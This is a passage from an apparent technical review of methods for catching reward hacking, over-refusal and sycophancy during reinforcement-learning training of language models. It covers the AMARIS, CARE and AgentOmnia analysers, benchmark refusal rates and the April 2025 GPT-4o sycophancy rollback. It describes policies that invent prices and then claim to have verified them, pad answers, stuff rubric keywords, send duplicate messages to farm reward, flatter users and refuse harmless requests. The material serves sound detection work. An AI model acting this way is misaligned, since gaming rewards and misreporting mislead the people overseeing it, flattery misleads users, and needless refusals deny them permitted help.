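But comparing an output with an anchor works only if a good answer can satisfy the rubric. In the cetirizine example, the correct answer is to approve the change, which the safety criterion, read literally, forbids. GPT-4.1 writes each anchor with the rubric in view, so it would either approve the change and fail the safety criterion, or refuse and fail to answer the question. Li and colleagues had two other models check each anchor against its rubric and kept only prompts whose anchors passed both checks, so they would probably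 have removed this prompt before training. They acknowledge that CARE assumes reliable rubrics and at least one valid reference answer. CARE is well suited to finding loopholes in a reasonable criterion, while the broader form in AMARIS lets the analyst report that the criterion itself is a mistake.

CARE uses the finding to tighten the rubric in the same model call. Its analyst writes out its evidence and reasoning before the revised list of criteria.

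### Four explanations for an undeserved score

A high score for a bad output can have causes other than reward hacking. In *AgentOmnia*, the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as searching a company's records and planning purchases. Each attempt takes place in a simulated environment and earns a reward of 0 or 1. The team uses a language model to audit suspicious high-reward attempts and sort them into genuine reward hacking, scorer failures, environment errors and overly lenient rubrics.

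Each cause calls for a different repair. If the scorer overlooked a clear violation, the developer needs a better scorer, and rewriting the rubric may not help. If a tool returned the wrong data, the policy may have behaved sensibly, and the attempt should not count. If the rubric omitted an essential requirement, it needs to be added. Treating all of these as hacking could penalise the policy for faults in the scorer, the tools or the rubric.

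In one of the team's examples, the policy had to plan a grocery purchase, made up prices for items that had none listed, and then claimed to have verified the total. In another, it had to select suppliers and found a plan that matched the best possible one. It claimed that the plan was optimal without comparing all the alternatives or proving that it could rule out the ones it skipped. For one kind of planning task in *AgentOmnia*, the rubrics are designed to check the decision and its key figures, not how the policy reached them, so a lucky guess like this one can earn the reward.

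The four causes can overlap. Invented prices earn a reward only if the scorer misses them or the rubric doesn't ask about them, so one attempt can involve both a hack and a faulty scorer. The cetirizine refusal is also hard to classify. The scorer misapplied the safety criterion to the useful answer if the criterion was meant to cover only dangerous changes, but the rubric is at fault if it was meant to cover every change. An analyst would need the scorer's marks and some record of what was intended to decide between these explanations. The team's account of the audit gives examples but no counts or error rates, so how well the model separates the causes is unknown.

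The team uses another set of instructions for failed attempts, which it publishes in full. Here the analyst does receive the evaluation result, along with a reference solution and the tool definitions. It has to separate the surface error from the decision that caused it. For example, the surface error may be a wrong order number, and the cause may be that the policy stopped searching after looking at the first of several orders.

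The analyst also has to determine whether the policy had retrieved the information it needed before it made the wrong decision, not just whether that information existed somewhere in the system. A policy that never looked up the information needs different training from one that looked it up and misread it. The analyst also considers whether the simulated user, played by another model, misled the policy.

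If the record doesn't give enough evidence to answer a question, the instructions let the analyst leave the field empty or enter "uncertain" instead of a plausible guess. The detection field in AMARIS has no such option. "Uncertain" would suit the cetirizine case, where it is unclear what the rubric's author meant.

### What it costs to read everything

Analysing every rollout takes more time and tokens than any other part of AMARIS. Averaged over 400 training steps, it took 2.32 million tokens and 426 seconds per step, which is 86% of the tokens and 63% of the time used by the whole pipeline for revising the rubric. Summarising the reports took another 192 seconds, and everything else took less than a minute. Wu and colleagues therefore use GPT-OSS-120B for the individual reports and keep GPT-5.1, a stronger model, for the later stages.

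The number of tokens needed for each report depends on how many rollouts a step contains. Wu and colleagues give a batch size of 256 and four rollouts per prompt. If the 256 are rollouts, each report takes about 9,000 tokens, including what the analyst reads. If they are prompts, there are 1,024 rollouts and each report takes about 2,300 tokens. The higher figure is more likely, because the long instructions and a rubric of about 20 criteria would alone fill most of 2,300 tokens. At 9,000 tokens each, reports on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs would take about 48 billion tokens.

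AMARIS avoids most of the delay by running the analysis in the background while training continues, with a rubric that is at most one version out of date. A full run took about 80 hours this way, about 5% longer than with a fixed rubric, compared with about 146 hours when training waited for each revision. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Reducing it would require shorter reports, fewer rollouts or an analyst that needs less computation.

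CARE examines only one in 16 of the policy's answers. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 96 prompts, or 1,536 in total, and the analyst examines 96 of them. This still increased the time per step by 41%, from 318 to 449 seconds, partly because the same call also revises the rubric. But the number of comparisons depends only on the number of prompts, so a developer could double the answers per prompt without adding comparisons.

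What a smaller sample misses depends on how the developer chooses it. Suppose a step has 256 rollouts and the analyst reads 26 at random, about a tenth. The tokens for individual analysis would fall by about 90%. If a behaviour occurs independently in a share *p* of rollouts, the chance that none of *n* sampled rollouts contains it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An analyst that reads 26 reports has a 26% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of rollouts, and a 77% chance of missing one that occurs in 1%. Reading all 256 would reduce the second figure to 8%. Over ten steps at 26 reports each, the chance of missing the rarer behaviour every time falls to about 7%, so random sampling would mostly delay the discovery of a behaviour that persists. The delay is longer if the behaviour is confined to a few prompts, and it does more harm if the policy is changing quickly, since every step before the discovery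 may strengthen the shortcut. These figures assume that the analyst recognises the behaviour whenever it reads an example.

Wu and colleagues tried revising the rubric every two steps and got slightly better results on most benchmarks. This is little evidence about sampling, because the revisions pooled the evidence from the steps in between. Li and colleagues suggest running CARE only at intervals, or only on samples likely to contain a hack, but leave this for future work.

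Reading only the highest-scoring answers, as CARE does, is an efficient way to look for reward hacking because the update strengthens those answers most. But the sample isn't representative, so it gives a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is. It can also miss harmful behaviour that doesn't score highly. In the earlier invented example, the assistant came to refuse harmless requests even though the scorer gave those refusals low marks. An analyst that read only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would miss the refusals whenever another answer was useful. Adding a small random sample would give it a chance of finding them.

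## Over-refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours to look for

Reading more rollouts helps only if the analyst can recognise a fault. Over-refusal and sycophancy are hard to recognise because a needless refusal can use the same words as a justified one, and flattery can use the same words as deserved praise. To tell them apart, the analyst often has to compare the output with another one, such as the policy's answer to a similar prompt, or to the same prompt without the user's opinion.

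### Why refusing pays

Many safety criteria are prohibitions, and a refusal satisfies all of them because it contains almost no content. As in the cetirizine example, a refusal loses points only on criteria that require something useful.

The incentive is stronger when the reward measures nothing but safety. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train a small model partly on harmful prompts, where the reward for the final answer is

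1 − (highest harmfulness score)

and an automatic moderation service supplies the harmfulness scores, one for each category of harm. A one-line refusal gets close to the maximum of 1 on any prompt. A careful and useful answer can't do much better and may do worse. Kim and Kumar therefore mix in harmless prompts, which earn a reward for helpfulness, to keep the policy from collapsing into strict refusals.

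Several studies link safety training to refusals of harmless requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that OR-Bench, a benchmark of 80,000 prompts, showed a positive correlation between safety alignment and over-refusal across 32 models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to superficial similarity between prompts: a model that learns to reject toxic prompts may also reject harmless ones that share their words.

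But a model does not have to over-refuse to be safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, many of them several generations old. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of the toxic ones harmfully. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both, at 0.8% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

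The two findings may differ partly because Al Hasan and Biswas count harmful answers rather than missing refusals, so a model can do well on their measure by giving a harmless reply to a toxic prompt. Either way, an analyst shouldn't excuse a needless refusal on the grounds that a safe model has to refuse a lot.

### What a refusal looks like

The clearest sign of over-refusal is that the model refuses without naming any harm an answer could cause. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's examples, a user wanted help with a website for debatable content, focused on freedom of speech. Llama-3-8B replied, "I cannot create a website that features debatable content." When another user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, the model declined to say anything that people might find discriminatory. Replacing "Jewish" with the name of another group, or with a hobby, would show whether that word had triggered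 the refusal.

Standard refusal phrases are weak evidence that a model has refused. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six commercial models and had two other models judge each reply. A search for typical refusal openings counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, but the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search counted 7.0% and the judges counted 11.5%, because that model opens its refusals conversationally.

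The judges had to decide what the user had received. Under Jordan's rules, answering the same question in a different way counts as compliance, while offering to do a different task counts as refusal. Giving marketing tips to a user who asked for a fake review is therefore a refusal. If a user asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and the model says that none does, the response counts as compliance because it answers the question.

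Jordan also chose 100 replies, mostly difficult ones, and labelled them without seeing the verdicts. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and their shared label matched Jordan's on 81 of the 89. In seven of the other eight, they labelled the reply a refusal or a partial refusal where Jordan labelled it an answer, so an analyst built on similar models may report too many refusals.

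Partial refusals are harder to spot. Suppose a user asks how to store bleach, and the policy replies that chemicals can be dangerous and that safe storage is important. The reply doesn't explicitly refuse, but the user still doesn't know where to put the bottle. *SafeConstellations* (2025) has a separate class, indirect refusal, for replies that suggest alternatives without answering the question. To check for vague hedging, the analyst can ignore the warnings and ask whether the user could act on what remains.

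*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) sets out metrics for two benchmarks. FalseReject counts a safe partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal as an error, so the same reply could improve one score and worsen the other. If a developer trains against the more lenient metric, the policy can appear to improve by replacing refusals with empty hedging.

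### Current results on over-refusal

XSTest consists of 250 handwritten safe prompts that look unsafe, along with unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused in Jordan's tests of August 2026. It also includes HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for comparison.

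| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

The models refused 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, although their XSTest results alone would suggest that over-refusal has almost disappeared. The three models that refused most often on HarmBench also refused most often on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. This looks like a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, but six models are too few to establish one. Some prompts labelled harmless in these benchmarks may also be debatable.

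The figures for Claude Opus 5 leave out prompts that a separate classifier blocked before or during the reply. On OR-Bench-Hard it blocked 17.4% of prompts, so the classifier, rather than the model, caused almost three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which Claude Fable 5 returned empty text for nearly every case in RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused none.

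An analyst can't diagnose an empty reply, and it shouldn't attribute a refusal to the policy when another program blocked the reply. On a second medical benchmark, 39 of Fable 5's 305 refused replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model had begun to answer those before the block. Developers who count refusals need to record which component produced each one.

### Matched prompts

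A pair of prompts with similar wording, one harmless and one harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?", helps show what the policy is reacting to. A policy that refuses only the second can tell them apart. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to the word "kill". If it answers both, it has a worse problem, but it would still get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmless prompts.

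Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence built 47 sets of three biology prompts on this principle, keeping the task the same within each set and changing only the protein. The three prompts in one set request molecules that bind tightly to a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin that US authorities control, respectively. They call these tiers benign, borderline and dual-use.

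Across 19 models, the rate of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. The overall rate did not show which models distinguished the tiers best, so Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

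Youden's J counts refusing the dual-use prompts as correct, which biologists could dispute. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether cautious filters prevent much harm or mainly obstruct legitimate research. Half of the 18 frontier models in the study often hedged on dual-use prompts but still helped. Such an answer may be a sensible compromise, but a yes-or-no count of refusals can't record it.

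An analyst working during training often has to decide for itself whether a request is safe to answer, which many benchmark judges don't have to do. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the judge's instructions state that the request is harmless, so the judge only has to recognise a refusal. Training prompts often come without such a label, and a cautious analyst may mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, just as a cautious policy might.

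Repeating a prompt gives less information than rewording it. Jordan took each harmless prompt that a model had refused and sent it four more times. The share of prompts that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these shares change a lot depending on how replies that the judges disagreed on are counted. Stable refusals are also hard for GRPO to correct, because it gets no training signal from a group of refusals that all have the same score.

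### Testing for sycophancy

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that preference data favours agreement and the reward model learns this preference. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that both people and preference models often choose well-written sycophantic answers over better ones. They then test how much sycophancy preference training adds, using three kinds of comparison that an analyst could also use.

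In the first, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then objects, at first simply and later with claims of expertise, an argument and a citation. Sycophancy is *regressive* when the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one and *progressive* when it does the reverse, and training should not remove the progressive kind. An analyst needs the earlier turns of the conversation and the right answer to tell the two apart.

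In the second, users describe their background and beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that match the user's view. A high score alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. To measure the influence of the user's opinion, a developer can ask the same question with opposite opinions and compare:

shift = P(answer A | user favours A) − P(answer A | user favours B)

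If the policy chooses A 90% of the time for users who favour A and 30% of the time for those who favour B, the shift is 60 percentage points. A third version with no stated opinion shows how often the policy chooses A by default. If that is 85%, then 55 of the 60 points come from the policy giving way to users who disagree with its default.

A third comparison uses the two sides of a conflict between two people. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, includes 1,591 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The first post in each pair is by someone the forum cleared of blame, and the second retells the story from the other person's side. A model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is speaking, though each reply could look reasonable by itself.

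Yang and colleagues ran versions of all three benchmarks on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training. The ELEPHANT scores in the table below are averages of four measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and they leave out the paired stories. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the three models, in percent.

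| Test | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 59–78 | 51–61 | 45–64 | 43–68 |
| Matches the user's stated opinion | 71–72 | 80–92 | 82–92 | 92–94 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41–53 | 75–84 | 74–88 | 74–87 |

Most of the increase in social sycophancy happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They don't establish what in that stage caused the rise.

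These results weaken the usual explanation without refuting it. The three models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, not through reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the study didn't test the process that explanation describes. It does show why an analyst shouldn't blame the reward for a flattering rollout at step 200 until the developer has given the same prompts to the model from before training and checked whether it flattered users less.

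### Politeness and substance

Suppose two policies correctly answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user insists that it is Sydney. One policy replies that many people think so, since Sydney is the largest city, but that the capital is Canberra. The other apologises and agrees with the user. Both are polite, but only the second has given up a correct answer. An analyst can check for this by ignoring the apologies and compliments and comparing the policy's claims before and after the user objected.

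Personal advice seldom has a reference answer, so researchers look at how a reply protects the user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* (2025) distinguishes signs in the wording, such as emotional reassurance and hedged language, from signs in the substance, such as telling users they were right or accepting a doubtful premise. For example, a user might ask how to make a partner stop being so selfish about seeing old friends. An analyst that searched only for warm language would flag a sympathetic reply that questions whether the partner is being selfish, and would miss a dry list of tactics that accepts the accusation.

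Avoiding criticism can also be sycophantic. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, links undue praise to people's wish for approval and withheld correction to their wish for autonomy. When a policy tells a user that only they can decide, it may be respecting that autonomy or avoiding an unwelcome answer. Which it is depends on whether the user asked for a judgement and gave enough facts for one.

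Human answers provide a baseline for measuring sycophancy. On 3,027 questions about personal matters, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that language models endorsed the user's actions on average 47% more often than human respondents. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, so they reflect particular, mainly American, norms. The study notes that endorsement in ordinary advice may not always be harmful, so an analyst can't tell from the excess which endorsements were undeserved.

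It is also unclear how well such measures match what people mean by sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* notes that researchers validated ELEPHANT's automatic scorers against human annotations. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) objects that the dimensions came from theory and that nobody had tested whether people experience them as distinct. A scorer could detect reassurance accurately even if many people regard it as kindness. An analyst's report is therefore more useful if it names the specific behaviour, such as "accepts the user's accusation without evidence", than if it says only "sycophantic".

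### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published two accounts of what had happened within the week.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial in OpenAI's separate tests. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down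 buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how adding a reward signal can favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Neither signal has changed, and each may still be useful by itself.

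Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk before, and the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

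OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended partly on whether users liked the answers. If people tend to like flattery, flattering answers raise both the reward in training and the result of the test.

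The testers' experience also shows the limits of reading outputs without a specific question in mind. They noticed that something about the model had changed, but described it as a matter of style. An analyst told to check for undeserved agreement might have given a more useful warning, but OpenAI published no such test, so we cannot know.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. For later releases, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early version, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. These are the company's own descriptions, and it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.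 Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one by one to see which mattered.

### Padding, self-praise, keywords and unsupported explanations

Other shortcuts rely on what Wang and colleagues call "survivor features", such as length, an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which accompany good answers but are easier to produce.

**Padding** increases the reward when extra items or length earn points. Its signs are repeated points, general reminders and introductions that restate the question. The analyst can check whether the user would lose anything if a sentence were removed. Length alone is weak evidence of padding, because a beginner may need steps that an expert would skip. Comparing the output with a shorter answer to the same prompt shows whether the extra text adds information.

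**Self-praise** raises the score when the scorer treats claims of correctness as evidence, as the judge in *OPD Before RL* did. It is also one of the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues plant in CHERRL. An honest report of a check can sound similar, but "I substituted x = 3 into both equations, and both hold" gives the reader something to verify, unlike "this solution has been carefully verified". The analyst should look for the work behind the claim and judge the answer again with the claim removed.

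A policy can earn points by using **rubric keywords** without the substance they should represent. If a medical rubric requires a discussion of drug interactions, a policy might write that "drug interactions are an important consideration" and name none. Shan and Shao describe such exploitation as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria. The analyst can therefore score the answer against a second rubric that describes the same quality in other words, for instance "names a medicine that the patient should not combine with this one". An answer with substance should satisfy both. A policy may also use the standard term because it is the right word, so the analyst has to check whether the policy uses it to explain anything in the surrounding sentences.

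**Confident but unsupported explanations** are the hardest to recognise from the text because they read as fluently as good ones. They can earn a high score when the scorer checks only the conclusion or treats a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. Typical signs are precise figures without a source, steps that assume the conclusion, and reasons that would support the opposite answer equally well. To check an explanation, the analyst needs a reference solution, the cited document or a record of the policy's tool use. If several rollouts reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, at least some of those reasons are wrong. A short explanation may still be sound if it leaves out only steps that its readers already know.

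The same caution applies to the reasons a policy gives for refusing. Kim and Kumar argue that in models with safety training, the reasoning written before an answer is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from harmful prompts on which four models rarely considered anything unsafe. Still, an analyst shouldn't assume that a stated safety concern caused the refusal, and a better test is to change the detail that supposedly made the request dangerous and see whether the model still refuses.

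### Signs, comparisons and innocent explanations

| Behaviour | Visible sign | Needed comparison | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Declines without naming a plausible harm | Harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording | The request really is dangerous, or another program blocked it |
| Partial refusal or empty hedging | Warnings and generalities in place of the answer | The reply without its warnings; a safe, complete answer | The facts are uncertain, or only some details are unsafe |
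| Giving up a correct answer | Reverses itself after an objection | The answer before the objection; a reference answer | The user was right or supplied new evidence |
| Echoing an opinion | Supports the view the user has stated | The same question with no opinion and with the opposite one | The policy gives that answer whoever asks |
| Excessive validation | Reassures the user and leaves out an important criticism | The same conflict told from the other side; human advice | The user behaved well or asked only for comfort |
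| Padding | Repetition and generic advice | A shorter answer with the same information | The reader needs the detail |
| Self-praise | Claims to be correct or complete | The answer judged without those claims | The policy reports a check that the reader can repeat |
| Rubric keywords without substance | Names a required topic but says nothing specific about it | A reworded rubric that asks for the same quality | The term is accurate and the explanation is elsewhere in the answer |
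| Unsupported explanation | Precise claims without evidence or working | A source, reference solution or tool record; other rollouts | The policy left out steps that the reader already knows |

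## Finding a pattern across rollouts and dating its start

Some shortcuts look harmless in any single output. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask if you have more questions" just seems polite. But in one training run by Wang and colleagues, closings of this kind appeared in a fifth of the highest-scoring answers at step 93, two fifths at step 103 and three fifths at step 111, because the reward included a bonus for the phrase. A model reading one of these answers could have quoted the closing, but it could not have told from that answer alone why the closing mattered.

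An analyst needs two comparisons to see such a pattern. Comparing high-scoring with low-scoring outputs from the same step suggests whether the phrase correlates with reward. Comparing early outputs with late ones shows whether the phrase is spreading. Once nearly every output contains the phrase, the first comparison no longer works, and only the earlier outputs can show that something changed.

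Both comparisons require more than a handful of outputs. Suppose a phrase occurs in 5% of early outputs and 20% of late ones. An analyst who reads 20 outputs from each period will find about one early case and four late ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. An analyst who reads 100 from each will find about five and twenty, which is unlikely to be chance.

### Summarising a step in two stages

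AMARIS produces a report on every rollout and looks for patterns by summarising the reports. GPT-5.1 reads the reports in chunks of 32, summarises each chunk, and merges the chunk summaries into one summary of the training step.

Like the individual reports, the summary follows a template. GPT-5.1 first records the health of the run (healthy, warning, critical or stagnant) and the phase of learning. It then lists the recurring behaviours, how common each is, and whether it helps or hinders the training goal. It also records the main reward-hacking risk with the evidence for it, the rubric's weakest criteria, the skills the policy has mastered, and a provisional plan for changing the rubric.

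In the instructions published by Wu and colleagues, a behaviour counts as a recurring pattern only if it appears in more than 15% of the batch. This keeps oddities out of the summary, but it can also hide a shortcut that is still rare. In a chunk of 32 reports, that means at least five. If a behaviour occurs independently in 5% of rollouts, a chunk has about a 2% chance of containing that many cases, and the chance that none of the eight chunks does is about 85%. GPT-5.1 could still enter the behaviour as a reward-hacking risk, because that part of the form has no minimum. But the polite closings rose from a fifth to three fifths of the best answers in 18 steps, so a behaviour that is too rare to list can soon become common.

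The percentages are also only estimates that GPT-5.1 makes while reading. A program could count the individual reports, since they all use the same fields, but the analyst chooses its own labels. It might call the same habit "length gaming" in one report and "verbosity" in another, and the program would have to treat these as one behaviour to get the count right.

AMARIS can also keep a separate rubric and memory for each prompt. A shortcut spread thinly across thousands of prompts would then be hard to notice, because no summary covers more than one prompt.

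### A searchable memory of earlier steps

A summary of one step shows what is common at that step, but not whether it is new. AMARIS therefore stores all reports, chunk summaries, step summaries and records of rubric changes in a database. Before revising the rubric, it retrieves the last four step summaries. It also has a model read the current summary and write ten search queries, for instance about the main failure, a suspected flaw in the rubric or earlier changes that went wrong. For each query, the database returns documents with a similar meaning from any point in the run, even if their wording differs.

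The two kinds of retrieval find different things. In the question about DNA gyrase, the policy gave the right answer with a generic explanation, and the recent summaries showed that this weakness had persisted over several steps. In the question about a missed dose of amoxicillin, the model searched for "refusal penalty backfire unsafe dosing advice" and found a record of an earlier change that had penalised refusals in general. After that change, the policy became too direct on dosing questions that really were dangerous. An analyst that saw only the latest steps could have proposed the same penalty again.

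The stored summaries also let researchers count behaviours over a whole run. Wu and colleagues examined 1,200 step summaries from three runs of 400 steps, in science, medicine and instruction following. In 334 of these steps, the rubric update was mainly meant to correct bad behaviour, and the researchers sorted these by hand according to the dominant problem in the summary.

| Dominant problem | Steps 1–80 | Steps 161–240 | Steps 321–400 | All 400 steps |
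|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length gaming | 31 | 14 | 4 | 78 |
| Formatting without substance | 25 | 13 | 3 | 71 |
| Over-refusal | 20 | 12 | 5 | 63 |
| Claims without evidence | 21 | 9 | 3 | 52 |
| Sycophancy | 17 | 5 | 1 | 37 |
| Keyword stuffing | 12 | 4 | 5 | 33 |

Every problem became less common, but at different rates. Over-refusal and keyword stuffing made up a quarter of the cases in the first 80 steps and almost half of those in the last 80. Keyword stuffing fell to four cases, rose to six in steps 241–320 (not shown) and ended at five. The policy may have learned new ways to stuff keywords after the rubric changed.

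These counts show what the summaries emphasised, which may differ from what the policy did. Each step contributes only its dominant problem, so a steady level of sycophancy would not appear in the table while length gaming was worse. AMARIS also does not determine when a behaviour began. A search by meaning returns the closest matches, not necessarily the earliest. Nobody knows when the behaviours in these runs actually started, so there is no way to check whether they appeared in the summaries promptly or a hundred steps late.

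### Language-model summaries and network features

A summary can also be convincing but not very useful. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by comparing language-model summaries with another way of finding patterns. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. Training ran for 25 steps, with 128 games per step. Each game produced about 50,000 tokens of messages, reasoning and moves, far more than a typical chat answer.

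A language model shortened each game to about 10,000 tokens and then summarised a sample of games from each step. Claude Opus 4.5 read these summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the policy's behaviour had changed. One was that the policy increasingly proposed peace just before attacking.

The other method used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads a text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any point. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as references to Napoleon. Yan and colleagues had Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, read the games, so they did not need access to the policy's own activations. They looked for features that became more or less active in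 the policy's text as training went on. A language model then described these features and grouped related ones. One group, made up of references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, showed the policy increasingly playing the part of an emperor.

To test the hypotheses, they took a 250-token extract from the first five steps and another from the last five, and asked three language models which was later. Each model answered once without a hypothesis and once with one. A hypothesis passed if it made the models' answers significantly more accurate. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated the hypotheses without knowing where each one came from, and 32 volunteers did a smaller version of the models' task.

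| Source of the hypotheses | Passed with language models | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0–1) | Made volunteers more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 7 of 12 |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the summaries, which did worst in both sorting tasks. One hypothesis, that the policy now had less trouble submitting its orders, reduced the volunteers' accuracy from 48% to zero. A developer therefore shouldn't trust a summary just because it sounds like something an expert would say.

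The short extracts in the tests put the summaries at a particular disadvantage, though, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. A reader needs most of a game to see that a player offers peace and then attacks, and an extract of 250 tokens seldom shows both. For the features, the test could centre one of the two extracts on the exact words that activated the feature. The low pass rate shows that readers could not apply most of the summaries to a short text, but the summaries may still have described whole games accurately. The volunteers' results are also rough, because each hypothesis came with only five pairs of extracts.

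A feature that tracked a rise in duplicate messages led Yan and colleagues to an instance of reward hacking. The policy earned one point for capturing a territory that counts towards the score and 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, so fifty messages earned as much as one capture. It learned to send the same message repeatedly. When the researchers investigated by hand, they found that it had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The two kinds of duplication increased together, and a simple text search confirmed both.

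They conclude that a rewarded habit can spill over into similar actions that earn no reward. An analyst who looked only at the diary would find no reward for duplicate entries and might dismiss them as a quirk. Together with the duplicate messages, the entries suggest a flaw elsewhere in the reward. The only evidence for the spillover is that the two habits rose together, since nobody repeated the training without the reward for messages.

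The features also distinguished this run from another that failed to improve. The average rewards of the two runs separated at step 9, but a simple classifier using 20 features could tell their games apart as early as step 6. Most of the difference came from a single feature that tracked whether the policy correctly used the command for ending a phase, which only the successful run learned to do. Three steps of warning out of 25 would be valuable, but the researchers had a successful run to compare with and knew which run was which. A developer with only one run would have had to recognise the missing skill without that comparison.

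### Planting a known shortcut

To measure how well a detector dates the start of reward hacking, researchers need a run in which they already know the shortcut. CHERRL provides this by planting one. The reward is

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × *b*

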